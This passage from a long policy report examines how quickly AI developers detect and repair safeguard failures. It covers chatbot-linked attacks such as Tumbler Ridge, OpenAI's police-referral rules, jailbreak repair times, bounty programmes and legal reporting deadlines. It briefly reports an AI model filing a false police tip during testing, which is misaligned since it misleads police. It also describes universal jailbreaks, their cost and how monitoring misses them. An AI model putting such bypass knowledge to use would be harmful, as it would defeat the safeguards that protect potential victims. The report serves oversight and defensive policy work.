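Only the project that was mostly desk work drops below 30 days. Even a very good model cannot make a project shorter than its practical work. This supports developers' view that biological projects give them more time to respond than shootings do, provided that the practical work takes weeks, which it may not for a trained insider.

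The period in which the attacker needs the model shrinks much more. In the middle row, 45 days of desk work become less than five. If the safeguards failed on the first day and the developer took 30 days to repair them, a third of the desk work would remain at the old speed, but at the new speed the attacker would have finished it more than 25 days before the repair and could carry on without the model.

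A repair would still help if practical work keeps raising new questions. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, people in the AI group each sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or roughly 850 over the sessions a typical person attended. People who rely on a model that much would notice its loss. But heavier users were no more successful at growing cells than lighter ones, so many of those questions may have been unnecessary, and a better model might answer the important ones early.

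Case records from the coming years may not clearly show how AI affects the time attackers take. If most of the desk work comes before the first practical step, AI would shorten planning but barely change preparation time, which is counted from that step. An investigator comparing purchase dates with attack dates could conclude that nothing had changed, even though AI had shortened the planning and the attacker had needed it for only a few days.

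## Attackers who used AI chatbots

Since early 2025, police, prosecutors and plaintiffs' lawyers have described people who consulted a chatbot before a real attack. Chat logs record the date and time of every message, so investigators could in principle date these cases more precisely than any in the older collections. But courts have released few of the logs, and the public dates are incomplete.

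The table covers five attacks for which officials or court papers mention ChatGPT or queries to an AI system. OpenAI is known to have noticed the attacker beforehand in only one, the Tumbler Ridge shooting, where it had more than seven months to act.

| Attack | First worrying conversation on record | When OpenAI noticed | What OpenAI did | Conversation to attack | Notice to attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
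| Las Vegas, January 2025 | No public date | No public date | Commented after the attack | Unknown | Unknown |
| Florida State University, 17 April 2025 | Two hours before; earlier ones undated | Late April 2025 | Gave police the account | At least 2 hours | None (noticed afterwards) |
| Pirkkala, Finland, 20 May 2025 | About late January 2025 | No public date | No public comment | Nearly 4 months | Unknown |
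| Tumbler Ridge, Canada, 10 February 2026 | June 2025 or earlier | June 2025 | Banned the account, told police after the attack | At least 225 days | 225 to 254 days |
| Acton, Massachusetts, August 2026 | No public date | No public date | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

In the Florida State case, the measured preparation time depends on which message is counted as the start. The accused student exchanged more than 13,000 messages with ChatGPT, going back to March 2024, and two hours before the attack he asked how the country would react to a shooting at the university, according to Orlando Weekly. The interval is 13 months if counted from the first message, but that includes everything he discussed with the chatbot. The evidence in his case includes just over 200 AI messages (Michigan Public, *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting*, 2026), which is under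 2% of the total. The American magazine Mother Jones (2026) reports that he had earlier written about suicide and asked what happens to school shooters in court, but it gives no dates for those messages. He was still using the chatbot three minutes before he opened fire.

A year after the shooting, the authorities were still examining whether he had planned it in advance, according to News4JAX (2026). If he hadn't, a response that takes days would have come too late, and only an automatic one could have worked in two hours.

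The attacker in the Finnish case took longer to prepare, and the case is better documented. A 16-year-old boy stabbed three girls at his school, and a court convicted him of three counts of attempted murder. Mother Jones, citing a CNN report on the court documents, writes that he had used ChatGPT for nearly four months to prepare. AI Incident Database's *AI search technology* is less definite about the tool, describing hundreds of searches or queries that court reporting linked to AI. Shortly before the attack he emailed news outlets a manifesto that set out a six-month plan, according to MAX Security, a consultancy that relied on media reports. If both figures are right, he had been planning for about two months before he turned to the chatbot. A developer that noticed him in his first few weeks of using it and needed a month to respond would still have acted before the attack.

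Much less is known about the other two attacks. The man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel was a suicidal veteran, and OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him only publicly available information, along with warnings. Massachusetts prosecutors say a 17-year-old used ChatGPT before killing his mother and younger brother, according to the OECD's *Teen Uses ChatGPT to Plan Family Murders in Massachusetts* (2026), an incident database entry with an AI-written summary.

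At least one plot ended before any violence. According to OECD's *French Teen Used ChatGPT to Plan Terrorist Attacks* (2025), French police arrested a 17-year-old student from Sarthe. He and his lawyer confirmed that he had used ChatGPT while planning attacks. The entry includes no dates for his conversations and no sign that OpenAI had noticed him.

### Why these cases say little about uplift

All five cases in the table became public because somebody attacked. People outside the companies can't count those who had similar conversations and didn't attack, so they can't tell from these cases how often such conversations lead to violence. The table may also omit other attackers who used chatbots, because investigators may not have looked for chat logs or may have found them and not disclosed them.

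A threat assessment specialist, who judges whether a worrying person is likely to become violent, told Mother Jones about half a dozen recent cases involving chatbots. Most concerned violence in corporate workplaces, and the chatbot use came to light only after investigations had begun for other reasons. He thought most companies do not know to look for it.

Consulting a chatbot also does not prove that it helped. OpenAI makes this argument about the Florida State attack, and its spokesperson told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that ChatGPT had given factual answers that anyone could find in public sources, and that it "is not responsible for this terrible crime". The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but the general point is sound, because ChatGPT had more than 800 million users by April 2026, about one person in ten worldwide. As that share grows, more attackers will have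 used a chatbot simply because most people like them do.

Practitioners who work with threatening people take the risk more seriously. Andrea Ringrose, a threat assessment specialist in Vancouver, told Mother Jones that vulnerable people can now put together in minutes a plan they could not have made alone. She has worked closely with such people, as few researchers have, but she did not compare them with people who lacked a chatbot, and someone who makes a plan quickly may still take a long time to carry it out. The two cases with the best dates both lasted months. The Finnish boy's plan ran for about six months, and the Tumbler Ridge attacker struck more than seven months after OpenAI first noticed her. Two cases are far too few to tell whether chatbots shorten preparation. A useful test would match a few dozen attackers who used chatbots with similar attackers who did not, and compare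 the time from first practical step to attack.

### Tumbler Ridge

Police and health services in British Columbia knew about the attacker long before OpenAI did. She had been suicidal, had been hospitalized against her will and had left school several years earlier. In 2023 police went to her home after she started a fire while on drugs. At one point they took guns from the house and later returned them, but the authorities say she used other guns in the attack.

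In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged her ChatGPT account, and staff reviewed whether she had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. One of the victims' lawsuits says the flag was for "gun violence activity and planning" (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). About a dozen employees looked at the conversations and some wanted to contact the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*. Edelson represents the victims, so it has an interest in the case, but OpenAI confirmed that staff had considered a referral (CP24, 2026, *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy*).

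The company decided that the case did not meet its threshold of imminent and credible risk, and banned the account. It also cited users' privacy and the distress an unnecessary police visit can cause a family as broader reasons for caution.

After the ban, she opened a second ChatGPT account, although OpenAI had a system meant to catch people who return after a ban for violence. The company has not published when she opened it. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) describes a media report that she discussed violent fantasies with ChatGPT in the months before the attack. An earlier article on her conversations did not describe its sources, according to *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (The Canadian Press, 2026), so the content of the later chats remains uncertain.

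On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five pupils and a teacher at a secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI began contacting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force, two days later. The company had noticed the first account in time, but it learned of the second too late.

On 26 February 2026, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would now report the first account, and that the company had begun working with outside experts on its criteria "several months ago". It is unclear when the looser criteria took effect. If they applied before 10 February, the banned account already met OpenAI's own test for a police report, and a review of old bans might have found it. O'Leary did not mention any such review.

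Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026, and 30 people who had been at the school followed on 2 September. The September plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators judged that the account "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the RCMP, but that the department in charge of public relations overruled them. OpenAI denies this. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said that the investigators report to him and that neither the public relations chief nor political considerations played any part in the decision.

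How much the new rules will help depends on which side is right. A looser threshold should prevent a repeat if the old one stopped the report. But if executives overruled staff who already thought the danger credible, changing who decides would matter more than changing the written criteria. Neither side has produced public evidence that settles the question.

It is also hard to know whether a report would have prevented the killings. Seven months is long enough for police to visit, talk to relatives and check for guns in the house. But police had already dealt with her, and more than a quarter of the lone attackers in the older samples were under suspicion of terrorism while they planned or prepared. A report would have given police something new, a sign that a troubled teenager was thinking about shooting people. Altman later apologised to the town for not passing it on.

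### How OpenAI decides when to tell the police

OpenAI has published more than other developers about how it reviews flagged accounts. After software flags an account, staff can dismiss the case, ban the user or refer the case for a more detailed investigation. In the small number of cases referred, staff rate the risk against set criteria and may consult mental health and behavioural experts. Users can appeal against a ban.

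The rules changed several times between the ban and the end of 2026.

| Date | Rule or change |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | Reviewers may report an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others; OpenAI does not report people at risk only of self-harm |
| By February 2026 | A user need not have mentioned a target, means and timing |
| 26 February 2026 | OpenAI promises Canadian police a direct contact and better detection of banned users who return |
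| 28 April 2026 | OpenAI publishes its review procedure and states that it notifies police of imminent and credible risks |
| July 2026 | OpenAI begins alerting parents with linked accounts when it closes a teenager's account for violence |
| 30 October 2026 | OpenAI announces that ChatGPT will be able to end chats fixated on violence, and that it may pause accounts |

The wording changed from "may refer" in August 2025 to "notify" in April 2026, which reads like a firmer commitment, but the danger must still be imminent. The looser criteria let reviewers infer imminent danger without a stated date, but a person who writes about killing people for months and never seems about to do it may still not qualify.

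Under the October changes, ChatGPT will automatically answer more cautiously when a user's recent chats contain warning signs, and it can close a conversation without waiting for anyone to read it. Only an automatic response could have worked within the two hours on record at Florida State. But a user whose chats keep ending learns that he has been noticed, and may go on planning where the company can't see it.

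Reviewers also see only part of what people type. More than nine million people used ChatGPT through paid business plans by April 2026, and the terms of those plans largely keep OpenAI from reading their chats. OpenAI reserves the right to check the accounts for safety, but one person in the industry told Mother Jones that companies do so only in exceptional circumstances, such as a subpoena. OpenAI may therefore never notice warning signs in these chats.

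### What the published numbers leave out

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, or about one for every four million users. The company has not published how many accounts it banned or paused for violence, or how many chats it ended, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). Without the number of flagged accounts, outsiders can't tell whether reviewers referred most of the worrying cases or hardly any.

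OpenAI wrote that the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news reports, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and the other about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. Police accused the farmer of discussing with ChatGPT, over two months, how he would kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. Rijo reports that the farmer was released on 13 August after 54 days in custody, with an electronic tag and a ban on approaching his son. His lawyer says he is innocent and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

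Going by these dates, he was arrested on about 20 June. OpenAI must have reported him before that, so the referral falls outside the quarter that the figure of 200 covers. The case may still be a success, since two months of such messages is more than most police forces get to act on. But nobody can say whether the arrest prevented a killing or followed a false alarm until a court has heard the case, and the same is true of most referrals.

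OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, with the first due in early 2027 and covering the second half of 2026. It has not said that the report will include referrals by country, bans or outcomes. It has also not published the figures that would be most useful for judging response time, which are the number of days from the first worrying message to the flag, from the flag to the decision, and from the decision to contacting the police.

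### Lawsuits over the failure to warn

Most of the pressure to report more comes from the courts. British Columbia sued OpenAI in California on 21 September 2026, accusing it of failing to warn the police about the Tumbler Ridge attacker (Blake, *B.C. Sues OpenAI Over Alleged Role in Deadly Tumbler Ridge School Shooting*, 2026). A few weeks earlier, the province's premier blamed the newest private suits on OpenAI walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The family of a Florida State victim wants more than a company rule, and argues in its suit that OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to alert someone when police might need to investigate, PBS reported.

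In June 2026, Florida became the first American state to sue OpenAI, on different grounds. It claimed that the company had marketed ChatGPT as safe, including for children, without warning users of its dangers. Florida's attorney general is also criminally investigating OpenAI over the Florida State shooting. Bond reports that OpenAI and other AI companies already faced more than 30 lawsuits over suicides, mass shootings and other harms involving chatbot users before the 30 new Tumbler Ridge complaints in September. Most of those earlier lawsuits were about ChatGPT. OpenAI responded to the first Tumbler Ridge suits by saying that it had a "zero tolerance" policy on the use of its tools for violence and had strengthened its safeguards.

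Florida's case rests mainly on what OpenAI told customers, so the state could win without creating any duty to call the police. The Tumbler Ridge suits address that duty more directly. A ruling that a developer must warn the police about a dangerous user would change how staff weigh the risk of missing an attacker against the risk of wrongly reporting a user. At present a company may be sued for missing an attacker but faces little consequence for a wrong report, so fear of liability would tend to increase reporting whether or not the extra reports were useful.

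### Whether companies should report more

The main argument for companies reporting more threats is that only they can see what a user types to a chatbot. When a threat appears on social media, neighbours, classmates or strangers may see it and call the police. Companies also know very little else about the user. In June 2025, reviewers had a set of violent messages, while the police had a record of a fire and of guns in the house. Combining this information requires one side to share it. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, argues that governments should require companies to report violent threats, because the people who now judge the safety systems are the ones who profit from them. Canadian authorities have said they will create such a requirement.

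Michael German, a civil liberties advocate who investigated violent extremists for the FBI, warns that such monitoring produces "lots of false alarms". To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that one in a million of 800 million users is preparing an attack, and that the software flags 90% of them and one in a thousand harmless users. Reviewers with a strict standard then report three-quarters of the flagged users who are dangerous and one in a thousand of those who are harmless. Reviewers with a looser standard report 90% of the dangerous and one in a hundred of the harmless.

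| | Dangerous users | Harmless users |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 800 | about 800 million |
| Flagged by the software | 720 | 800,000 |
| Reported by strict reviewers | 540 | 800 |
| Reported by looser reviewers | 648 | 8,000 |

With strict reviewers, 40% of the reports concern somebody dangerous, compared with 7.5% with looser ones. Looser review catches 108 more dangerous people but also sends the police to 7,200 more harmless ones, about 67 for each extra dangerous person. The real numbers are unknown, and more accurate software would improve all of them, but any rule aimed at a very rare kind of person involves some trade-off like this.

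Whether so many false reports are acceptable depends on what the police do with them. If an officer makes a phone call and visits once, 67 wasted visits may be justified to stop a shooting. If a report can lead to weeks in custody, as it did in Brazil, the harm is much greater. German also points out that police have often failed to react properly to reports they did receive, and sending them many weak ones would probably make that worse. Threat assessment specialists prefer to have trained people from mental health services and the police gather more information before anyone decides how to intervene. That takes time, perhaps weeks, but there was plenty of time in a case like Tumbler Ridge.

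Privacy is a separate objection, and it would hold even if the software made no mistakes. People tell chatbots about their depression, their marriages and their violent thoughts partly because they expect nobody else to read them. If they expect a police visit, some will stop confiding. When someone with violent thoughts says nothing, the chatbot has no chance to help and the company gets no warning. OpenAI cites the privacy of these conversations as its reason for not reporting people who threaten only themselves.

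Users can also switch to another service. One specialist told Mother Jones that people often get around platform bans, and described a recent offender who did so and then sent threatening material to victims from at least ten email accounts. Other companies' chatbots are easy to reach, and nobody monitors an open-weight model running on a private computer. This is a strong argument against relying on bans, which alert the user and leave him free to continue, but a much weaker one against telling the police, who can act on a report whichever chatbot he uses next. A Canadian law enforcement source thought the ban in the Tumbler Ridge case looked like an attempt to limit corporate risk by cutting ties with the user.

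## How fast AI developers notice and repair failures

Banning a user or reporting them to the police doesn't fix the safeguard that failed, so other people can still exploit it. Developers have said how quickly they expect to repair such failures. In incidents in 2026, they often dealt with a weakness within hours or weeks of learning about it, but one failure lasted eleven months.

### Anthropic's repair times

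Anthropic's safeguards report of May 2025 is the most explicit public account of how a developer plans to repair its safeguards. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a 2025 blog post, compared what four developers had published about preventing biological misuse. It found a reasonable outline and decent evidence from OpenAI and especially Anthropic, but almost no information in Google DeepMind's report.

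Anthropic gave a time for each kind of repair.

| Task | Time |
|---|---|
| Retrain a filter on a new jailbreak | 30 to 40 minutes |
| Test the new filter | 1 to 2 hours |
| Release it to users | Sometimes days more |
| A small repair from start to finish | Often 1 to 10 days |
| A repair that needs a new kind of defence | Weeks to months |
| Investigate and correct a change that weakens the safety argument | 30 days |

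Retraining and testing take less than three hours, so most of a ten-day repair is spent deciding what to do and releasing the fix. Anthropic says its speed depends on how widely known the jailbreak is, how much of the model's ability it unlocks, what the repair costs and how much the repair would inconvenience ordinary users. A jailbreak that few people know about may therefore wait longer. It is also unclear from the word "often" how many weaknesses need the slower repair.

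The 30-day limit applies to developments that could seriously weaken Anthropic's case, such as universal jailbreaks becoming easy to find. It matches the month that Clymer and colleagues gave their hypothetical developer, but it starts only when Anthropic learns of the problem.

Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. This is reassuring if an attacker needs steady help from the model, as Anthropic assumed, but less so if one successful session is enough.

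Suppose jailbreaks appear at regular intervals and each works for *w* days before the developer fixes it. If a jailbreak is available on a fraction *f* of days, the chance that a 30-day project overlaps with at least one is *f*(*w* + 30)/*w*, capped at 100%.

| Each jailbreak works for | Chance if available 1 day in 10 | Chance if available 1 day in 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 100% | 100% |
| 5 days | 70% | 100% |
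| 10 days | 40% | 80% |
| 30 days | 20% | 40% |

Quick repairs look worse here only because the calculation assumes the same share of days with an opening however long repairs take, so shorter openings must be more frequent. But if Anthropic's estimate is right and repairs take five days, an attacker who needs one session in a month would probably get one.

### How well a quick repair works

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested adapting a filter to each new attack instead of trying to build one that nobody could beat. The researchers took one successful example of each kind of jailbreak, had a language model write many variations, and retrained a filter on them. Attacks of the same kind then succeeded less than 1/240 as often, and altered versions less than 1/15 as often. The experiment assumed that the developer could recognise afterwards that a jailbreak had worked,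 so it measured how well the repair worked but not how long it would take to notice the failure.

Anthropic tried the method on about 16,000 prompts from people it had invited to attack an earlier filter. It sorted the prompts by date, trained on variations of the earlier half and tested on the later half. Attack success fell from 11% to 0.53%. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would have needed about six attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once before the repair, and about 130 after it. The extra attempts are a real obstacle, especially since each failure gives the developer another chance to notice. But the people who wrote the later prompts were not trying to beat the repaired filter, so an attacker who was might succeed more often.

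The repair also raised the share of questions the filter wrongly blocked in a set of difficult but harmless biology questions, from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought that training on more harmless examples would solve this. Until it does, each quick repair makes the model a little less useful to biologists, which gives the developer a reason to hold off on repairing jailbreaks that look minor.

Filters also need regular updates even if nobody reports a jailbreak. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected jailbreaks and ordinary requests from February to December 2023. A filter trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Weekly retraining on the filter's own judgements, with no further human labels, cut the share missed from 4% to 0.3%. This works when jailbreaks change gradually, but the researchers warn that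 it fails against a completely new kind. Their data predate the stronger filters that developers now use.

Anthropic was also confident in 2025 because jailbreaks usually made a model's answers worse. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on the company's own models in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. Jailbreaking reduced performance by an average of 33.1% in Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, but by only 7.7% in the much more capable Opus 4.6. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, recommend that safety cases stop relying on this effect. A jailbreak that stays open for a few days is therefore more useful to an attacker than Anthropic's original estimate implied.

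### Repairs in 2026

The repair with the clearest dates involved Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how researchers at Amazon got the model to identify software flaws that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 |
| 12 June | The US government, having learned of Amazon's findings, imposes export controls, and Anthropic suspends access for all users |
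| 30 June | The government lifts the controls, and Anthropic announces a new filter |
| 1 July | Users regain access |

Anthropic says testers spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the release without finding a universal jailbreak. Amazon's method wasn't universal either, and several less capable models could find the same flaws. Still, outsiders found a gap within three days of the release, or before it. The new filter blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless coding requests more often.

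Suspending access ended the exposure, so the response took at most three days. If Anthropic had kept the model running until the new filter was ready, it could have taken up to three weeks. The filter may have been ready sooner, since the 18 days of suspension included discussions with the government. Anthropic cut off everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality as the order required. The case shows how fast a developer can shut off a model, but a developer acting on its own would probably not do so over a minor jailbreak.

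Some weaknesses take much longer to repair. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) describes an attack that two AI companies learned about at least six weeks before the paper appeared in February. Both were still working on defences then, and the researchers warn that no single patch can remove the weakness. In May, Zhu and colleagues reported that the attack got past Anthropic's latest filter in 92% to 100% of their tests. The weakness belongs to Anthropic's "weeks to months" category, and the repair has already taken more than a month.

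Companies take longer still to repair ordinary software. *SoK* (2026), a review of how AI is changing the search for software flaws, examined 1,417 notices from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' reports to software companies and gives them 120 days to respond. The median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026, so companies seem to finish just before the deadline. A ten-day filter repair would be about ten times as fast, though retraining a filter is a smaller job than changing a program that millions of machines depend on.

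The review also shows that, among software flaws listed as under attack within 90 days of publication, the median delay from publication to listing was two to five days. If attackers take up published jailbreaks as quickly, they would have several days to use one even if the developer fixed it in ten days.

### What the newer documents promise

After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each jailbreak gets a score on four measures:

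- how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has
- how many different tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easy it is to find

The sum sets a minimum rating, which reviewers can raise, for example when no quick repair exists. If the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, the rating is 0 regardless of the other scores.

The scale sets priorities but no repair deadlines. Anthropic says it will begin deploying preliminary measures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. These steps should shorten the time between a report and the first response, but neither helps with a jailbreak that nobody has reported. The scale also covers only cyberattacks, while the long weapons projects that Anthropic worries about are biological.

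OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also retests its safeguards against jailbreaks found earlier, so that old weaknesses do not return. GPT-6 Astra refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that look risky, which could protect against a dangerous user even before anyone finds the jailbreak he is using. These measures reduce the number of repairs needed, but a refusal rate doesn't measure how long a successful jailbreak keeps working.

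Google doubts that quick repairs are possible. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, quote the company as saying that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". They disagree because developers can now block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The evidence partly supports both positions. Peng and colleagues' method works quickly on variations of a known jailbreak, but the attack disclosed in early 2026 resisted repair for months.

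Fast repairs such as Anthropic's matter less if the next jailbreak is easy to find. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models in July 2026 with combinations of publicly known techniques. They found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. They found 63 in 1,000 random attempts for xAI's Grok 4.5, at about $58 per jailbreak, and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 per jailbreak. When a new universal jailbreak costs about $58, repairing one reported example in a day barely slows an attacker.

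The results also show that one company's repair offers limited protection, because an attacker can switch to another capable model. Public safety may therefore depend on how quickly the slowest capable developer responds, but each company publishes figures only for its own models.

### How long failures go unnoticed

Anthropic's worst known delay was on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an account of the company's August 2026 risk report, its filters against biological weapons did not run there. This lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these filters, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and outside vendors had vetted them, often without checks that could have stopped a dangerous applicant.

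A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging, so no reviewer would have seen a suspicious conversation. Anthropic later had one of its models read every message people had sent in that period. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, nearly all from the company's own teams or deliberate tests. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, but Anthropic concluded that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

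The same platforms had a second failure. A few contractors exploited a flaw to use models they had no permission to use, including the highly capable Mythos Preview. The flaw was open for several weeks before an outsider tipped off Anthropic in April 2026, and Mythos Preview ran without biological filters for roughly two of those weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the flaw the same day.

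In July 2026, during Anthropic's own testing, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune reported in October that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report it, which the police called unacceptable. No user had bypassed a safeguard, so the case doesn't measure how quickly developers respond to jailbreaks, but it shows that they can be slow to discover and disclose a model's behaviour even in their own tests.

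The table compares these delays with the two jailbreaks of early and mid-2026.

| Failure | Found by | Time before anyone told the developer or it noticed | Time to restrict access or repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters off for contractors | No public account | Up to 11 months | Unknown |
| Contractors using models without permission | Outside tip | Several weeks | 90 minutes to contain |
| Fable 5 jailbreak | Amazon researchers | At most 3 days after release | Same day to suspend, up to 18 days for a new filter |
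| Attack disclosed before February 2026 | Outside researchers | Unknown | More than 6 weeks |
| False police tip | Anthropic | Up to 2 months, including reporting | Not applicable |

Five incidents are too few for an average, and four of them come wholly from one company, which may disclose more than its competitors. In the contractor cases, though, most of the response time passed before the developer learned of the failure. For the attack disclosed before February, the repair took longer than learning of the failure.

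### Monitoring and rewards for finding jailbreaks

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that it had put less emphasis on searching past conversations for jailbreaks because the results were not "actionable enough to prioritize". It still lists such monitoring among its defences against people using Fable 5 for hacking. Its other ways of learning about a biological jailbreak depend mostly on someone talking about it, selling it or claiming a reward.

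A threat report from Anthropic (2026) describes misuse cases from December 2025 through August 2026, including people who used its models for cyberattacks, but a list of known cases can't show how many others went undetected.

Anthropic now pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak of its biological filters, up from $26,000 in 2025. An average of more than 100 people a month have taken part in the program since May 2025. They use accounts that Anthropic can monitor, so it can learn of a successful method almost as soon as they find it.

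Bounty participants had missed a lot, however. In October 2026 Anthropic compared an automated attack system with the best submissions to bounties it had run between April and September. Across eight questions and three generations of filters, the automated system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, compared with weeks to months for the participants.

Anthropic can run the system on a new filter before release, so it should sooner notice the kinds of weaknesses the system can find. But the result also weakens the company's argument that an attacker is unlikely to find a good jailbreak well before the hunters do, because in 23 cases a better jailbreak existed that no participant had submitted. An outsider with a similar system might find such jailbreaks too, although few lone attackers could build one at present.

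### Why researchers don't always report

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that many people who find jailbreaks have no good way to report them. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only leading developers that offer a concrete route, and researchers must apply and sign a confidentiality agreement to join their biological programmes. Anthropic's agreement bars participants from discussing even repaired jailbreaks without the company's consent. It isn't clear whether someone who finds a method that works on several companies' models may warn the other companies.

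When researchers publish a jailbreak or post it on social media instead of reporting it privately, attackers and the developer can learn of it at the same time. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their reporting programmes, or have no such programme. Google's users can mark an answer as unsafe, but they can't explain how they obtained it or find out whether anyone acted. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with examples that included guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Any repair time xAI might have published would have left out a report like this.

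Both have a stake in the question, since Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests safeguards for developers, and Barton-Cooper describes his own reports. They may also understate what reporting channels exist. Anthropic lists an email address where any user can report a jailbreak, though the xAI example shows that having an address doesn't guarantee that anyone reads messages promptly. Anthropic's newer channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open because anyone can use it without a confidentiality agreement. Researchers may warn other developers, and they may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The channel pays nothing and doesn't cover biological weapons.

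Fear of lawsuits may also slow developers down. Legal scholars have warned that a company that records a danger creates evidence for anyone who later sues it for negligence. A company might then prefer not to acknowledge a report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have no direct evidence that this has happened, but they suggest creating an independent body, which would help either way. It would receive jailbreak reports, pass them to every affected developer, and publish how long each took to fix the problem. Software security has had such a body since 1988. Without one for AI, outsiders have to rely on the few cases that developers choose to describe.

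Jailbreaks that nobody reports are harder to deal with. Some people keep the methods they find so they can use or sell them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to help plan attacks. A lone attacker who finds or buys a working method has good reason not to report it. Better reporting channels would not change that, though they would make it more likely that somebody else finds and reports the same weakness.

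### Legal deadlines for reporting

Governments have begun to set deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the authorities, but none of these rules requires a developer to repair its safeguards by a given date.

| Place | Deadline | When it starts |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | When the developer learns that its model was involved |
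| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | When the developer discovers the incident |
| New York (from 1 January 2027) | 72 hours | When the developer concludes, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred |

The European figures come from the code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and they can show compliance by following the code. California's rule is in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and New York's is in the RAISE Act.

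All three deadlines run from when the developer learns of a problem, so a failure that goes unnoticed for eleven months breaks none of them in that time. The laws also focus on harm. California's definition of a critical safety incident mainly covers events that have caused death, injury or catastrophe, along with some cases in which a model deceives its developer. It would generally exclude a universal jailbreak that someone has posted online but nobody has yet used to hurt anyone. The European definition of a serious incident also requires harm to have occurred.

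A report can still speed up a repair if the authority that receives it puts pressure on the developer. The US government put pressure on Anthropic over Fable 5, though it did so through export controls and acted on Amazon's findings, not an incident report from Anthropic, and no one had been harmed.

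## A simulation of a one-month response

No law sets a deadline for repairing safeguards, so anyone who says a month is soon enough has to argue for it. Clymer and colleagues made the most explicit attempt in May 2025, in an example safety case for an imaginary developer. They simulated how risk would grow after a jailbreak. In the simulation, risk took three months to pass the developer's limit, so they concluded that a one-month response was fast enough.

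Their case covers one route to harm by one kind of attacker, a novice with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. Clymer and colleagues leave the type of harm open, but parts of their argument mention novices developing pathogens, and the assumptions suit a long biological project much better than a shooting.

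### From red-team results to a risk estimate

The developer first asks experts to write harmful requests that represent what a novice would need to know. A red team, people paid to attack the safeguards, then tries to get answers, and the developer records how long each member spends per answer. A second team measures how long a banned user needs to open a new account, and the developer adds that time to the first team's results. To avoid underestimating novices, the developer hires skilled people, pays them bonuses for success and lets them tackle the easiest requests first.

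These times feed into a model with seven inputs.

| Symbol | Meaning | Who estimates it |
|---|---|---|
| a | Expected number of attempts per year | Experts |
| D | Expected damage from one success | Experts |
| T | Time a novice invests in an attempt, with density f_T(t) | Experts |
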